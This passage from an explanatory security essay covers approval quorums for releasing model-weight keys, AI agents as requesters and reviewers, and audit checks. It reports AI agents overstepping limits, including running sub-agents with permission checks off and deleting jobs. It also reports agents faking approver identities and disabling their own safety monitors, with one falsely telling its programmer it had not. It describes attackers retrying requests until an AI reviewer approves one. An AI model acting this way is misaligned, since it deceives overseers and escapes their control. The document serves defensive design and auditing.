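The last two rows show the risk of appointing many approvers to get faster answers. If the system only counts approvals, a thief whom several people have turned down can wait for the others to answer. On average, three out of ten reviewers will miss the problem, which is the number of approvals the thief needs.

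Thales's rule that one refusal is final avoids this, but it also means one mistaken approver can block legitimate work. If the requester tries again, the system should show the new reviewers that somebody refused the earlier request and why.

The company can also hide each reviewer's vote until the others have voted. This takes no extra time, but it doesn't help if the reviewers discuss the request first or rely on the same misleading summary.

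### When an agent makes the request

AI agents now launch and delete cluster jobs, so some approval requests will come from software. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

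In another case at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, according to ai.rud.is. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and nothing stopped it. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered the sub-agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

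If the sub-agent had launched jobs instead of deleting them, each new server could have received a key, possibly without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on such clusters. By the end of August, the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

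An agent can also supply a second approval itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of the institute's security tests, in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One identity was a second account that posed as another person endorsing the change, according to a passage from the institute that Simon Willison quotes on a weblog.

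AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the test does not show how often agents would do this in normal use. But it shows why a quorum should count people, not accounts. A key service can require each approver to sign with a hardware key that the company handed to a particular person. That would stop an agent from inventing an approver, although the agent could still deceive a real one.

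The incident is also evidence for human review. The maintainer could read the code and probably lost little by refusing it. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

In October, two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One, which was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

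For an approver, the false denial matters more than the motive. If an agent writes both the change and the summary, a reviewer who reads only the summary has not checked the change. The key service should also enforce approval instead of relying on an agent to wait for it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so an agent might forget to wait.

### AI as a reviewer

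An AI reviewer can read every request at any hour, even when 500 restart requests arrive at 3 a.m. In Anthropic's study, its automatic reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue that the user has already agreed. A key service could similarly give its AI reviewer the changed code and the signed job approval, but not the requester's commentary.

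In the same work, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer of key requests could likewise treat approval of one training job as approval of a larger one.

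Human and AI reviewers may also miss the same things. Anthropic's figures imply that the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the AI blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or 5%, so both missed 110 commands. Adding the testers' review to the AI's would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Careful experts would probably add more, but requiring a human signature after an AI review does not automatically add much protection.

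Attackers can improve their odds by trying different requests until the AI reviewer approves one. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer against attacks designed by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, the reviewer still missed 7% of them. If an attacker could submit ten such requests, each with an independent 7% chance of approval, the chance that at least one would succeed is 52%. If the system stopped the attacker after three refusals in a row, as Claude Code does, that chance would fall to 20%.

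False alarms are a problem at scale. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would refuse keys to about eight of the 2,048 servers whenever the example training job started from scratch. AI review therefore suits changes to jobs, images and policies better than individual key releases, which the key service can check with exact rules.

Reviewing everything also costs money, and companies do not always pay for it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's main monitor of prompts and answers covered 25% of the important actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools.

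People also have to take the alarms seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

The same company, and often the same model, may produce both the request and the review. If Claude writes a change and Claude reviews it, one error in training can affect both the change and the review. An intruder who can replace the model or edit its instructions may also control both. A company could use another developer's model as the reviewer, but it would have to run that model on its own machines or show a competitor its security code.

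In 2025, Claude helped with routine code review at Anthropic, especially for less sensitive files, and sped up the review of minor updates to changes that people had already approved. This is a sensible use of AI, but an attacker might wait for the first approval and then add the malicious line in a minor update.

It seems best to let an AI reviewer reject a request or ask for more information, without counting its approval towards the quorum. Anthropic describes its reviewer as no replacement for "careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the software that loads model weights is high-stakes infrastructure. The testers' results suggest that people need much better conditions than a stream of prompts to review carefully.

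### The case for approving less often

A few well-informed decisions may constrain a thief more than thousands of quick approvals. The example fleet needs 26 decisions in eight weeks if people approve both its jobs and its software images. If three approvers each spend two hours on every decision, the total is 156 hours. If people instead approved every key release, at a minute per vote, about four hours of releases would take the same amount of staff time.

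Preventing theft depends mainly on how likely the approvers are to catch the bad request, because a thief may need only one release to steal a model. They are more likely to catch it if they spend two hours reviewing the code than if they spend one minute looking at a server number. The usual objection to a wider approval, that one bad decision covers many releases, is therefore weaker than it appears. A wider approval does give a thief more time and more machines to exploit a flaw, so it still needs limits.

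The British change boards are a more serious problem for this argument. They reviewed major changes, not thousands of prompts, and still rejected few of them. According to HSF Kramer, participants in the FCA's workshops blamed incidents after major changes on complexity and the difficulty of dividing the changes into smaller parts. Reducing the number of approvals can therefore backfire if engineers put more into each one, because a reviewer who can understand 214 changed lines probably can't understand a quarterly update of 40,000.

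The example fleet's rate of three new images a week seems a reasonable compromise. Each change is small enough to read, and approvers have time to read it before the next one arrives.

When people approve releases only rarely, some events also go unreviewed, such as an intruder starting extra replicas of approved software. Software has to detect these events, for example by comparing the number of replicas with customer demand.

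### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can test whether a company's approvals are a formality without reading the weights or the company's research code. The measures below are most useful together, because a company could make any one of them look good.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases that trace back to an informed approval | Match every key release to a signed approval and the information its approvers saw | Releases with no match, or approvals of a bare hash |
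| Refusal rate | Count refusals and requests that approvers sent back with questions | None in a year |
| Time per decision | Compare the time a reviewer had the change open with its length | Hundreds of lines approved in seconds |
| Planted bad requests | Submit realistic requests that approvers should refuse | Any approval |
| Routes that bypass the quorum | List every way to obtain a key and the people each one needs | A route that needs fewer people than the quorum |

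Software can match every release to an approval, so the auditor does not need to sample. If 300 randomly chosen releases all had valid approvals, up to 1% of releases could still lack one, at 95% confidence, or as many as 184 a day in the example fleet.

The auditor should also compare the key service's log with a separate record of each use of the wrapping key. If the cloud provider recorded 18,390 uses on a day when the key service logged 18,384 releases, someone has to explain the six extra uses. Even if the counts match, a machine may have obtained its key with forged attestation.

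A refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. If one request in 10,000 is bad, a perfect approver refuses 0.01% of them and one who approves everything refuses none. When requests are rare, a year of records is too little to tell the two apart. Setting a target for refusals would only encourage approvers to reject honest requests. Questions to the requester are better evidence that the approver read the request.

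An auditor can directly measure what approvers catch by planting suspicious requests. These might include an image whose loading program also writes the weights to an output file, or a job that asks for twice the usual number of servers. The auditor should arrange for the key service to withhold the real key even if everyone approves. Some requests should arrive at night or during an outage, when refusing is hardest.

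Testing approvers with planted bad requests takes longer when approvals are rare. If the approvers catch all 12 requests that an auditor plants in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 10%, they would have to catch 29 in a row. The example fleet's approvers make about 170 real decisions a year, so planting 29 requests in a year would make about one request in seven a test. This would add a lot of work, but it would also give approvers a reason to expect a bad request.

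The auditor should report the smallest number of people who can cause a key release by any route, including routes that bypass the normal approval process. A company may require three approvers for each new image but let one administrator edit the release policy alone. Its real quorum is then one, or zero if an agent can make the same edit without human approval.
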